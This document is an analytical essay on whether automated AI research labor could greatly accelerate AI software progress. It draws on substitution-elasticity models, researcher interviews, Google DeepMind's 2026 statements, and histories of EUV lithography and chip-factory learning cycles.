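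Economists summarize such possibilities in a formula for how inputs combine. Davidson and Houlden's model, which gave a 15-fold speed-up for a 900-fold increase in labor, uses the Cobb–Douglas form. With equal weights, and without λ (the penalty for working in parallel), it is

speed = L^0.5 × C^0.5

where L is labor and C is experiment compute, both measured relative to today. A 900-fold increase in labor makes progress 30 times as fast, and there is no ceiling. A company with a fixed number of chips could reach any speed by adding enough researchers.

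At the opposite extreme, the scarcer input sets the pace:

speed = the smaller of L and C

If a company already has enough researchers to keep its chips busy with worthwhile experiments, a 900-fold increase in labor then changes nothing.

A more general formula covers the cases in between:

speed = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. As ρ becomes very negative, the elasticity approaches 0 and the scarcer input determines output.

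| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 900 times the labor | Speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 30 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (scarcer input sets the pace) | 1 | 1 |

When inputs change little, an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 between researchers and computing power gives nearly the same results as an elasticity of 1. But at 0.8, adding researchers alone can raise research output at most 16-fold. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1 and call this an important assumption. It is hard to test with past data because companies have added chips and researchers at the same time.

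Some evidence suggests that labor can replace a good deal of computing power. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasters asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power. According to Davidson and Houlden, the researchers expected to progress 40 percent more slowly. The Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights predicts a 68 percent slowdown, so the researchers thought they depended on computing power less than the formula implies. From this answer and a few assumptions, the forecasters estimated that a 900-fold increase in labor would make software progress 21 times as fast.

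But an automated workforce would face a much larger cut than tenfold. With 900 times the labor and no more chips for experiments, the computing power available per hour of research labor would fall 900-fold. A researcher who can manage with a tenth of their usual computing power by dropping the least useful runs may have no runs left that they can spare when cut to a nine-hundredth.

The copies also need chips to run. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights, a company progresses fastest when it uses half of its chips to run researchers and half for experiments. Progress is then 29 percent slower than if the same researchers needed no chips and the company could use all of its chips for experiments.

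### What five AI researchers expected

In 2024, Forethought interviewed five people about the 900-fold increase. In the scenario, the company had its usual supply of computing power, still growing at its recent pace, plus enough to run the copies. They guessed that AI progress as a whole would be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed how unsure they were. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labor would not speed up progress enormously.

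They agreed that labor would help small experiments more than large ones. Small experiments need little computing power and mostly take people's time to write the code. Companies usually test the code for large runs at a smaller scale first, so those runs lose little time to bugs. However, one of the five pointed out that some techniques work only at scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the earlier language models GPT-1 and GPT-2, so someone who tested it in 2019 could have dismissed it.

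The five disagreed about how much researchers could improve their choice of experiments. One thought that skilled people already choose well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another believed that a few experiments provide most of the value, so researchers who could pick those out would gain a great deal. This disagreement bears on the substitution question because labor replaces computing power well if the best experiments are far better than average and good judgment can identify them in advance, but not if people recognize them only afterward.

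Several suggestions avoided large experiments. A company could put its copies to work on prompts, on the software that lets a model use tools, or on specialized versions of a model, none of which needs much computing power. One researcher proposed having an organization of copies produce high-quality work to train the next model. These approaches can make AI systems more capable, but they mostly add to the existing paradigm. If labor moves to experiments that need little computing power, less of it may go to successor paradigms that need a lot of computing power to test.

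Five people are a small sample, and Forethought found them through its own professional contacts. Forethought describes their views as most typical of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Davidson and Houlden got an average speed-up of fivefold from the overall estimates, but 14-fold from the same people's separate estimates for each source of improvement. People may forget some benefits when they give a single number, or count the same benefit several times when they go through a list.

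### The SlowCorp thought experiment

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company called SlowCorp, which has far less labor than today's AI companies but just as much computing power for its research. In Davidson and Houlden's version, leading AI companies have one-thirtieth as many researchers as they do now, each thinking at one-thirtieth of normal speed. Most people would expect progress to be much slower. If so, labor matters a great deal, which Davidson and Houlden take as a sign that a company with 900 times today's labor might progress much faster.

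The comparison challenges the common intuition that computing power is the main limit on AI research. Someone who holds this view should expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as a normal company, but few people expect that.

Yet removing labor can slow progress greatly even if adding labor would speed it up only a little. With one nine-hundredth of the labor, the Cobb–Douglas formula predicts progress at one-thirtieth of the normal speed. The speed falls to about 1/110 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, to about 1/450 with an elasticity of 0.5, and to 1/900 if the scarcer input sets the pace. SlowCorp does worst under the assumptions that make extra labor least useful, because when neither input can easily replace the other, losing either one slows progress greatly and adding only one helps little.

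Greenblatt and Lifland's reasoning works better if people are mainly unsure about the weight of labor rather than the elasticity, because a bigger loss at SlowCorp then does imply a bigger gain from automation. For example, if labor's weight in the Cobb–Douglas formula is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same 900-fold change in labor makes progress about 230 times slower or faster, depending on its direction.

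Much depends on whether today's companies are near the point where extra labor stops helping. They are unlikely to be there by chance, but their budgeting could have brought them there, since a company that watches its spending avoids buying chips its staff cannot use well and avoids hiring people who would have to wait for chips. However, human researchers have been expensive, so companies may have stopped hiring long before more researchers would have stopped being useful.

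### The case for large speed-ups

Forethought considers two obstacles to rapid progress on a fixed supply of chips. The chips limit how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. Forethought argues that better software eases both problems because experiments and training then need less computing power. It estimates that the computing power needed to train a language model of a given quality has halved about every six months. At that rate, the company with 20 large trials a year could run 80 of the same quality a year later with the same chips. If automated researchers made software progress faster, the computing power needed for each trial would also fall faster, and an early shortage might not last.

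Findings by Gundlach and colleagues weaken this argument. Forethought relies partly on an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360, most of it from methods whose advantage had grown because training budgets grew. At a very small budget of 10^16 arithmetic operations, they put the total gain over a decade at perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop growing too, and further gains would have to come from new methods. The computing power needed for small trials would also fall much more slowly than Forethought's estimate suggests. However, a company with a large, fixed supply of chips that found a successor to the transformer could still get its full benefit at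 that scale.

Davidson and Houlden based their forecast on a simulation in which the computing power for experiments stays constant after AI takes over all AI research. They think software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so they count eight years of software progress as four years of overall progress.

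| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Whether progress speeds up further depends on r, the number of times that software efficiency doubles when research labor doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. With an r of 1.2 and a combined exponent for labor of 0.3, their equations make each doubling only about 3 percent quicker than the one before. In a typical case, then, most of the speedup comes from the initial jump.

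If computing power is fixed, r is multiplied by labor's weight in the formula. If labor and computing power count equally, r falls by half. If labor's weight is one-third, the computer vision figure falls from 1.4 to about 0.5, and progress would slow down after the initial jump. The median of 1.2 also includes an upward adjustment because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous.

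Their simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check whether a new system is safe or legal, but US law could come to require a pause. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the US Congress require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a breakthrough model. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), the company could not use the model to develop its successor during that time.

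Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in one year would require either enormous efficiency gains or a major paradigm shift, and they consider the shift more likely. They calculate that 30 years of progress without more chips would require software to become 10^30 times as efficient, but they estimate that the remaining room for improvement is a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. Their forecast assumes smooth trends and does not model a new paradigm or a stall in the current one soon after automation, so they acknowledge that real outcomes could be more extreme in both directions.

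This makes the forecast an uncertain guide to how long a transition would take. If a successor needed six years of research at the recent pace, an eightfold speed-up would cut that to nine months, provided that work on it sped up as much as other software research. Much of that other research consists of small refinements, which can usually be tested with little computing power. A successor whose benefits appear only at scale would need a larger proportion of large trials, so its speed-up would probably be smaller.

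### What Google DeepMind reported in late 2026

AI already does much of the programming at leading laboratories, so the effect of extra labor should be starting to show. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

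Huxiu reports that in September AI produced 91.3 percent of code changes at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. But people usually still directed the work. Only 11.9 percent of merge requests, the packages of changes that programmers submit for inclusion in the main code, went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

These figures fit the view that computing power is the limit, but they fit equally well with the view that human attention is. If people must steer nearly nine out of ten packages of changes, the need for their attention may be slowing the laboratory down, and full automation would remove that limit. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Google's experience in 2026 is therefore better evidence about a company with much faster programming than about one with 900 times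 as much research labor of every kind.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on November 29, he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links self-improvement to the faster releases of the Gemini 4 models.

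The situation may have changed between the two statements, since the code figures describe September. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If improvements are becoming harder to find, AI help could be essential to keeping progress at its old pace, and so be a major factor without speeding it up. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in general terms about a company's recent successes.

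A laboratory could test the competing explanations directly by doubling the AI labor available to some teams and the experiment compute available to others. Suppose AI has already multiplied the laboratory's effective labor by 30 while its experiment compute has stayed the same. The Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights predicts that either change would make a team 41 percent faster. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 0.5, doubling the labor would make a team only 2 percent faster, while doubling the compute would make it 94 percent faster. The test would have to cover work on new approaches as well as refinements, because the results could easily differ between the two.

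## Extreme ultraviolet lithography: a successor known for three decades before use

AI experiments run on chips, and the most advanced chips are printed with extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which took 38 years to get from the first laboratory work to products on sale. For much of that time, companies and governments pursued several possible successors to the old printing method in parallel. EUV is therefore a rare chance to see how parallel search affects a transition that involves hardware.

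### Printing circuits with light

Lithography puts the circuit pattern on a chip. As Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) describes it, a machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a chemical that softens where light hits it. Workers wash away the soft parts, and another machine etches the pattern into the bare silicon. Chipmakers repeat this dozens of times for each chip.

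Kemp and Wurm (2006), in *EUV lithography*, give the standard formula for the finest pattern a machine can print:

half the distance between lines = k × wavelength / NA

The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. The number k describes the rest of the process, which becomes harder to control as k gets lower. The most direct way to print finer lines is to use light with a shorter wavelength.

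In the mid-1980s, chipmakers used mercury lamps with wavelengths of 436 and 365 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Deep ultraviolet lasers, at 248 and later 193 nanometers, were the next step, and the industry already knew that they too would reach a limit. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, but air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror loses about 30 percent of the light, so only 1.4 percent is left after twelve mirrors.

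### A skeptical audience

EUV became possible when researchers learned to make mirrors for these wavelengths out of many very thin layers. The first people to test such mirrors, in 1981, wanted them for microscopes and telescopes. In 1984, Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, began to consider using them to make chips. He made the first images and presented them at a physics meeting in 1986, where, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, the audience was highly skeptical. Some listeners seemed unwilling to believe that anyone could form an image by bending X-rays, as people then called this light.

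American researchers had a similar reception. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, reports that researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs sent the US government a proposal in 1986 and got an "extremely negative" review. The reviewers thought silicon chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometers. Two years later, Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented a design and met such hostility that he vowed never to talk about the subject again. Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, a history published by the Dutch machine maker ASML, relates that a Bell Labs executive, Bill Brinkman, called Hawryluk a week later and went on to persuade the Department of Energy to pay for research. With one supporter who had access to money, Hawryluk did not need to convince the rest of his audience.

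Labor was scarce in these years. Kinoshita worked with about five other people at NTT, which preferred other methods but let the group continue. Yet the method already worked in principle by 1990, when Bell Labs printed 50-nanometer features. The best chips in production still had 180-nanometer features at the end of the decade.

Support for EUV grew in the 1990s. Intel, the leading maker of processors, approved $200 million for it in 1992. A year later the researchers changed the technology's name from "soft X-ray" to "extreme ultraviolet", partly because X-ray lithography had a bad reputation and the new name sounded like an extension of deep ultraviolet. When the Department of Energy cut its funding in the mid-1990s, Intel kept the American teams together, and in 1997 it formed a consortium, EUV LLC, that paid all the costs of EUV research at three national laboratories. Japan and Europe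 set up their own programs in 1998.

### The rivals

The chip industry's mid-1990s roadmap called for a new printing method by 2005, but nobody knew which one it would be. In 1997 a task force of SEMATECH, the American industry's research consortium, ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors, behind X-ray, electron and ion projection lithography. A funder who backed only the top three would have missed the method the industry eventually adopted.

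Researchers from the major companies met that November to compare five options but selected none, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech litho meeting* (1998). X-ray was the most developed, but an electron method called SCALPEL got the most votes in an informal poll. Estimated costs ranged from $50 to more than $160 per chip layer, compared with less than $25 for deep ultraviolet.

| Method | Main backers | Main problems | Outcome |
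|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | IBM, NTT, Mitsubishi, Canon | No lens to shrink the pattern, so the mask had to be as fine as the chip | Nearly all chipmakers had dropped it by 2001 |
| Electron projection | Lucent with ASML and Applied Materials; IBM with Nikon | Slow; electrons heated and distorted the mask | ASML left in 2001 and Nikon in 2005 |
| Ion projection | Siemens, IMS | Slow; large and expensive ion sources | Development ended in late 2001 |
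| 157-nanometer light | Nikon, Canon | Lenses of a brittle crystal that cracked under heat | Nikon stopped in 2005 |
| EUV | Intel, later ASML | Weak light source, mask defects, cost | First products in 2019 |

X-ray lithography had strong support. Tech Monitor lists thirteen Japanese companies in one X-ray consortium, and IBM installed a particle accelerator at a chip plant to supply the rays. *IBM advanced lithography facility* (Lesoine and Leavey, 1998) reported that five years of work there had proved the method viable for making chips. About three years later, almost everyone had given it up. The mask had to sit a few thousandths of a millimeter from the wafer, and the companies never found a good way to make masks that were fine enough.

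Electron projection was too slow. *Charting different roadmaps for lithography at Japanese litho firms* (Resor, 2001) reports that the IBM and Nikon machine was expected to print 30 200-millimeter wafers an hour. Optical machines were expected to print 120 to 150 300-millimeter wafers an hour. The electron machine would therefore have covered about a tenth of the area per hour.

Ion projection may instead have ended because the industry decided in the last quarter of 2001 to concentrate on EUV. IMS Nanofabrication, the Austrian company that developed ion projection, reached a resolution below 50 nanometers that same year. EUV's success is imperfect evidence that it was the best candidate, because it received billions of dollars after the decision and the others did not. But beam strength fundamentally limited the speed of both particle methods, so more money might not have saved them.

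Several companies backed more than one method. In 1999 ASML joined both the American EUV consortium and a venture to develop SCALPEL, and it also took part in a European ion projection project. It closed the SCALPEL venture in early 2001 because it expected EUV to print faster and serve more generations of chips. As in the atomic bomb program, some of the work on the losing methods was useful later. Canon thought its X-ray research would give it a head start in EUV, and IMS now supplies machines that write the patterns on EUV masks.

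Pursuing several technologies in parallel protected the industry from a bad choice. Most of the rivals to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography were gone by the end of 2001, but EUV still needed eighteen more years of work. A longer list of candidates might have included something easier to build, but nobody seems to have been short of ideas. Resor notes that the main alternatives had hardly changed since 1978.

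### Deep ultraviolet light outlasts the forecasts

The industry missed its 2005 deadline for a new method without much harm, because engineers found ways to keep using 193-nanometer light. The most important was immersion, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer and allows an NA of up to 1.35, higher than is possible in air. With k at 0.31, the formula gives lines about 45 nanometers wide. An EUV machine with an NA of only 0.25 could print the same lines with k at 0.83, which is far easier to control.

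Nikon and others had put hundreds of millions of dollars into a newer technology, 157-nanometer light, but ASML followed the advice of Burn Lin, a researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and used immersion with the old wavelength. Immersion let the industry go several more years without needing 157-nanometer machines or EUV.

Chipmakers printed still finer patterns by splitting one layer into two or more passes, with the lines of each pass falling between those of the last. This worked, but it was slow and expensive. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometer chip (the name of a generation, not a measured width) needs 34 lithography steps with deep ultraviolet but only nine with EUV. *The Impact of EUV on the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Jones, 2018) says each exposure adds about a day and a half to production. If that holds for all 25 extra steps, EUV shortens each wafer's production by more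 than five weeks.

Each extension of the old method made EUV look less necessary. In the lecture *Lithographic technologies that haven't (yet) made it*, Pease (2005) argued that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it, and called the continued pursuit of EUV "irrational". Another speaker that year predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." A few years later, the lithographer Chris Mack bet a Lotus sports car that EUV would disappear from the field's main conference by 2011, as IEEE Spectrum's *I believe in EUVL I do I do* reports.

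Pease also predicted, correctly, that nothing would displace optical lithography in mainstream chipmaking within ten years. EUV took fourteen. A company that believed this forecast could reasonably have invested elsewhere, but if every company had done so, there would have been no EUV machine even in 2019.

### What took the time

The light source was the hardest problem. The program began with six candidate designs, which its members met every six months to rate. They initially ranked the design that fires a laser at tin last, but it later became their top choice. In its final form, the laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second with two pulses each. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma hotter than the surface of the sun.

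*Progress report* (Harned, Roux and colleagues, 2003) lists light sources of 4 to 10 watts, while production needed more than 100. By 2006 a design using an electrical discharge had reached about 80 watts in short bursts, but heat was already slowing its progress. The laser design stayed at a few watts for years, until the California company Cymer got it past 10 watts in 2013. *2015 Source Workshop* (Bakshi, 2015) reports 80-watt sources in use two years later. Engineers eventually reached 250 watts.

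Power mattered because it set the speed of the whole machine. Kemp and Wurm, who worked on EUV at SEMATECH, use this formula:

wafers per hour = 3,600 / (overhead + energy needed per wafer / power reaching the wafer)

Overhead is the number of seconds the machine spends moving and aligning each wafer. In the paper's example, overhead is 27 seconds, and a 115-watt light source exposes a wafer with very sensitive resist in 9 seconds. The table extends the example to other light sources and to a resist that needs twice as much light.

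| Power of the source | Wafers per hour, sensitive resist | Wafers per hour, resist needing twice the light |
|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 28 | 15 |
| 80 watts | 90 | 68 |
| 115 watts | 100 | 80 |
| 250 watts | 116 | 102 |

A better resist could make up for a weaker source, so separate teams could work on the same problem by improving either one. But the best resist of 2006 needed about twice the light that the 115-watt target assumed. Resist makers also couldn't improve their resists without EUV machines to test them on, and they had hardly any access to one until about 2004, when four small test machines became available in the United States and Japan. Ten thousand more chemists in 2003 would mostly have been waiting for access to a machine.

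Masks had to be nearly free of defects, with a target of fewer than 0.003 per square centimeter, or less than one per mask. In one study, a particle 25 nanometers wide, buried under the mirror layers, raised a bump only 1.5 nanometers high. Visible-light inspection tools could not find the bump, but it changed the width of a printed line by 20 percent.

The mirrors also had to last 30,000 hours of use while permanently losing less than 1 percent of their reflectivity. EUV light causes traces of water vapor to damage the mirrors, and it leaves carbon on their surfaces. The longest tests published by 2006 implied a lifetime of 726 hours.

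ASML shipped its first pre-production EUV machine in 2010, but customers did not sell a product made with EUV until 2019, when Samsung put the first EUV-made chips into a phone. The 2010 machine was too slow, and chipmakers had to adapt their masks, resists and design software to it, with each change affecting the others. TSMC and ASML engineers worked together until a machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV program in 1997, had once predicted volume production in 2006, and he told a workshop in 2019 that he was 13 years late.

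### Billions before the first sale

EUV LLC spent more than $270 million in six years. By some estimates, the industry had spent more than $20 billion by 2014, five years before the first product. The expected price of a machine rose from $15–20 million in 2001 to $120 million in 2010. The newest version, which has a higher numerical aperture, costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

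The cost drove out competitors. Canon stopped developing EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, which left only ASML. ASML was short of cash, so in 2012 it sold a 23 percent stake to its three largest customers. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer for $2.5 billion and put more money into the light source.

The customers had to pay for years of development with no assurance that they would benefit. Intel, which had supported EUV since 1992, began to use it in production only in 2023, after TSMC and Samsung. A company that expects its rivals to gain as much as it does has a reason to let them pay instead. Intel paid anyway, but few other companies in the industry could afford to.

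After many years of little progress, the source's power rose from about 10 watts to 80 within two years of the Cymer purchase. This suggests that a lack of money had been a large part of the problem. But Cymer had also just found that hitting each droplet twice gave much more light, so the improvement may have come from the idea, the money or both.

### How much sooner EUV could have arrived

VerWey divides the history into four phases, which allow a rough estimate of what abundant researchers might have changed. The table's third column shows the case where they cut the early research to one year and affect nothing else. In the last column, they also make half of the later work four times faster.

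| Phase | Actual years | Early research cut to one year | Half of later work also 4 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research, 1981–1992 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Applied research, 1993–1997 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Consortia and prototypes, 1997–2009 | 13 | 13 | 8.1 |
| Commercial development, 2010–2019 | 9 | 9 | 5.6 |
| Total | 38 | 27 | 17.2 |
| First products | 2019 | 2008 | 1998 |

Shrinking the early research phase alone makes the transition 1.4 times faster. Even if research were instant, the speedup would be at most 1.5 times by Amdahl's formula. The larger saving in the last column depends entirely on the guess that labor could speed up half of the engineering.

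We can replace that guess with assumptions about what caused the delay. Suppose extra researchers solve technical problems four times faster and halve the time lost to disbelief, because they can produce convincing results sooner. They don't shorten delays caused by missing funds or by physical waiting, such as building a prototype or running a lifetime test. Suppose also that one of these four causes accounts for 17 of the 26 years after 1992, and the other three account for three years each. Early research still takes one year.

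| Main cause of the later delay | Years from 1981 to first products | First products |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved technical problems | 12.8 | 1993 |
| Disbelief | 16.3 | 1997 |
| Missing funds | 23.3 | 2004 |
| Physical waiting | 23.3 | 2004 |

So the same workforce could have brought EUV forward by 15 years or by 26. The history isn't enough to tell which row is closest, partly because the causes of the delay reinforced one another. Slow progress on the light source made people doubt EUV, and that doubt made it harder to raise money for the light source.

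Unsolved problems probably took the most time, since the list from 2006 is mainly technical and the light source alone took more than a decade. But engineers could seldom solve these problems just by thinking. They had to build a source, run it, see what broke and build another. Much of this time was therefore also physical waiting. If researchers had only doubled the speed of this work, the first row would show 1998 instead of 1993.

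Disbelief slowed the technology mostly before 1992, in the phase that the calculation already shortens to a year. More results might not have convinced the doubters, because Kinoshita had already shown his audience actual images. The work also lacked funds. Cheap automated researchers would have lowered its cost, but nobody has published how much of the $20 billion went to salaries rather than equipment.

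All these dates are probably too early, because they assume that engineers in the 1980s could have done the later work at the same pace. They would have had weaker lasers, slower computers and cruder measuring instruments. Even in 2006, Kemp and Wurm thought the laser design needed cheaper and more reliable lasers to become competitive. Other industries were developing some of this equipment for their own purposes, and EUV researchers would have had to wait for it or invent it themselves.

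An EUV machine would also have found few buyers in the 1990s, when deep ultraviolet printed a layer for less than $25. Kemp and Wurm expected chipmakers to need EUV for the 32-nanometer generation, near the end of the 2000s. If the old method became expensive for the industry then, EUV came about ten years late, and an arrival in 2008 would have captured nearly all of the benefit. In the first calculation, cutting the early research to one year would achieve this, but that year would have had to be 1981, when nobody is known to have considered using the new mirrors to make chips.

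## Factories, physical tests and capital as limits on hardware transitions

EUV may be an extreme case because its light source was exceptionally hard to build, but that was a problem inside one machine. A chip factory contains hundreds or thousands of machines, and a new kind of transistor or material has to work with all of them. Engineers can only find out whether it does by making chips.

### One learning cycle

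A leading-edge wafer goes through thousands of process steps. To test a change to one of them, such as a different temperature for laying down a thin film, engineers start a batch of wafers with the new setting, wait for it to pass through the remaining steps, and measure the yield, which is the share of chips that work. Then they look for the causes of the defects, choose another change and start another batch.

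Most of this time is spent waiting for wafers. A wafer typically needs 120 days to pass through a 2-nanometer process, as van Gerven reports in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (2025). The table uses invented numbers for the rest, with six cycles for a new process and 30 days in each for engineers to analyze and plan.

| Situation | Days per cycle | Cycles | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
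| Human engineers | 150 | 6 | 900 |
| Analysis and planning take one day | 121 | 6 | 726 |
| Better experiments also halve the number of cycles | 121 | 3 | 363 |
| Wafers also take 50 days instead of 120 | 51 | 3 | 153 |

Nearly instant analysis makes the work only 1.24 times faster. Researchers could save more time by choosing more informative experiments, so that they need fewer cycles. Real factories overlap cycles by starting new batches before the old ones finish, but a change that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

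An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States explains why chipmakers still have to run physical wafers. A change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350, and existing models do not fully capture such interactions. Sensors may miss the signal that would reveal the cause, no matter how skilled the analyst is. Some faults appear only when a factory runs a thousand wafers a day, so a process that works on test wafers can still fail in production.

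Physical and chemical processing accounts for only part of the 120-day wait. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, says it can cut the wait to 50 days, or to 15 for urgent batches. If an urgent wafer needs only 15 days, an ordinary one in the same factory presumably spends most of its 50 days waiting its turn. A factory could therefore test a successor much faster by processing the test wafers first, but this would delay the wafers it sells.

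Rapidus gets its shorter times by processing wafers one at a time instead of in groups. With this method, some machines handle fewer wafers and the equipment is more complex and expensive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. The company is spending more capital to save time, and it has not yet shown that the method works in mass production. Its first test was quick, with working transistors 12 days after the first batch started, according to Converge Digest, but a test transistor probably doesn't need all the layers of wiring in a finished chip.

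Learning has slowed as chips have become more complex. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the time from a finished design to a commercial yield at three to six months for older processes and about a year for advanced ones. One reason is that processing wafers in groups gives engineers fewer opportunities to measure and adjust.

### More than ten years of work on nanosheets

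A transistor's gate is an electrode that switches a current on and off. In the finFET, the design that leading chips used until recently, the gate covers three sides of a thin upright fin of silicon. In a nanosheet transistor, the gate surrounds each of several flat sheets, so less current leaks when the transistor is off.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Big Changes In Architectures, Transistors, Materials* quotes Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, as saying that the company had invested in nanosheets "for over 10 years" to be confident enough to introduce them in its 2-nanometer generation. By Dosi and Yu's definition, semiconductors as a whole are the paradigm, so nanosheets are normal progress, and even a change within a paradigm can take more than a decade.

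A larger effort might have taken less than ten years. FinFETs were still improving, so TSMC had no urgent need for a replacement, and a company can invest in an idea for years with only a small team. But a larger effort would not have saved much time on finding candidates, because the industry already has a list of later designs. One of them, the complementary FET, stacks the two types of transistor used in chips on top of each other. According to Semiconductor Engineering, it had been at the design stage for more than a decade and was still several generations away.

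TSMC keeps improving its products during these long developments by working on several generations at once. According to its *Annual Report 2016*, TSMC was increasing production of 10-nanometer chips that year, preparing the 7-nanometer process for its first trial production, and making test masks for the 5-nanometer process. In its *2019 Annual Report*, TSMC expected volume production of 5-nanometer chips in early 2020, more than three years after that early work. DIGITIMES describes two TSMC teams that take alternate generations, with 18 to 24 months for each, and that compete with and support each other.

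With overlapping projects, a company can introduce a new generation every two years even if each takes five to develop. Extra researchers could start more projects early, which would make new generations more frequent without shortening any single project. A field that has not started developing its next technology would still have to wait the full five years.

TSMC has also used people to approximate an automated workforce. In 2014 it put more than 400 research staff on its 10-nanometer process in three shifts, so that work could continue around the clock. Liu (2014), in *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal*, reports that they received 30 percent more base pay and 50 percent larger bonuses than their colleagues. The company began to increase production in the last quarter of 2016, about two and a half years later. Nobody knows how long the work would have taken with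 one shift, but TSMC evidently thought quicker human responses were worth paying for. Night shifts save time when a result would otherwise sit unread until morning, but they don't shorten the time wafers spend in the machines.

### Two forecasts of faster hardware

Forethought expects AI to speed up hardware progress despite such delays. It estimates that bringing new chip technology into use takes many months, but this estimate covers very different kinds of work. Factories can often start making a new chip design immediately, while an improved EUV machine must first be built and installed, and new materials can take even longer.

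Hardware progress could accelerate because better chips allow more and better AI researchers, who then improve the chips further. Historically, each doubling of all hardware research inputs has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Doubling labor alone would produce fewer, because factories and equipment are inputs too. If labor accounted for half the effect, each doubling of labor would still produce two and a half doublings. Forethought estimates about a 65 percent chance that AI work on chip technology could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

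Forethought also expects the delays to shrink, because the work with the shortest delays is the easiest to automate, and the resulting AI progress could produce inventions that shorten the rest. This is plausible for construction and scheduling, but Forethought doesn't say how a wafer could get through thousands of manufacturing steps sooner.

It estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if it approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computation must use. The remaining factor of 10,000 would have to come from new paradigms, which must go through the same slow steps.

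The Samsung engineer is much less optimistic about the next few years. They estimate that an AI doing all digital office work at ten times human speed would make growth in the output of advanced chips 20 to 30 percent faster, raising it from 14 percent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent. After three years, the factories would produce only 8 to 11 percent more chips than they would without the AI. The engineer's reasons include the supply of EUV machines, the need for real wafers, concrete that takes about a month to reach full strength, and equipment tests that last weeks or months. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little because machines already do nearly everything in a leading factory except repairs. The engineer calls the estimate a guess, based on three years of work in chip factories.

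The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The engineer's forecast covers two or three years, and Forethought also expects chip production to respond last. More importantly, the engineer estimates how many chips factories will make, not how soon a successor technology will arrive. A new transistor could make each chip far better without any increase in output. The engineer lists a completely different way of printing chips among the developments that would change their mind.

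The engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure is correct. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025 and 44 in 2024. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for the year. It planned to add 30 percent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110.

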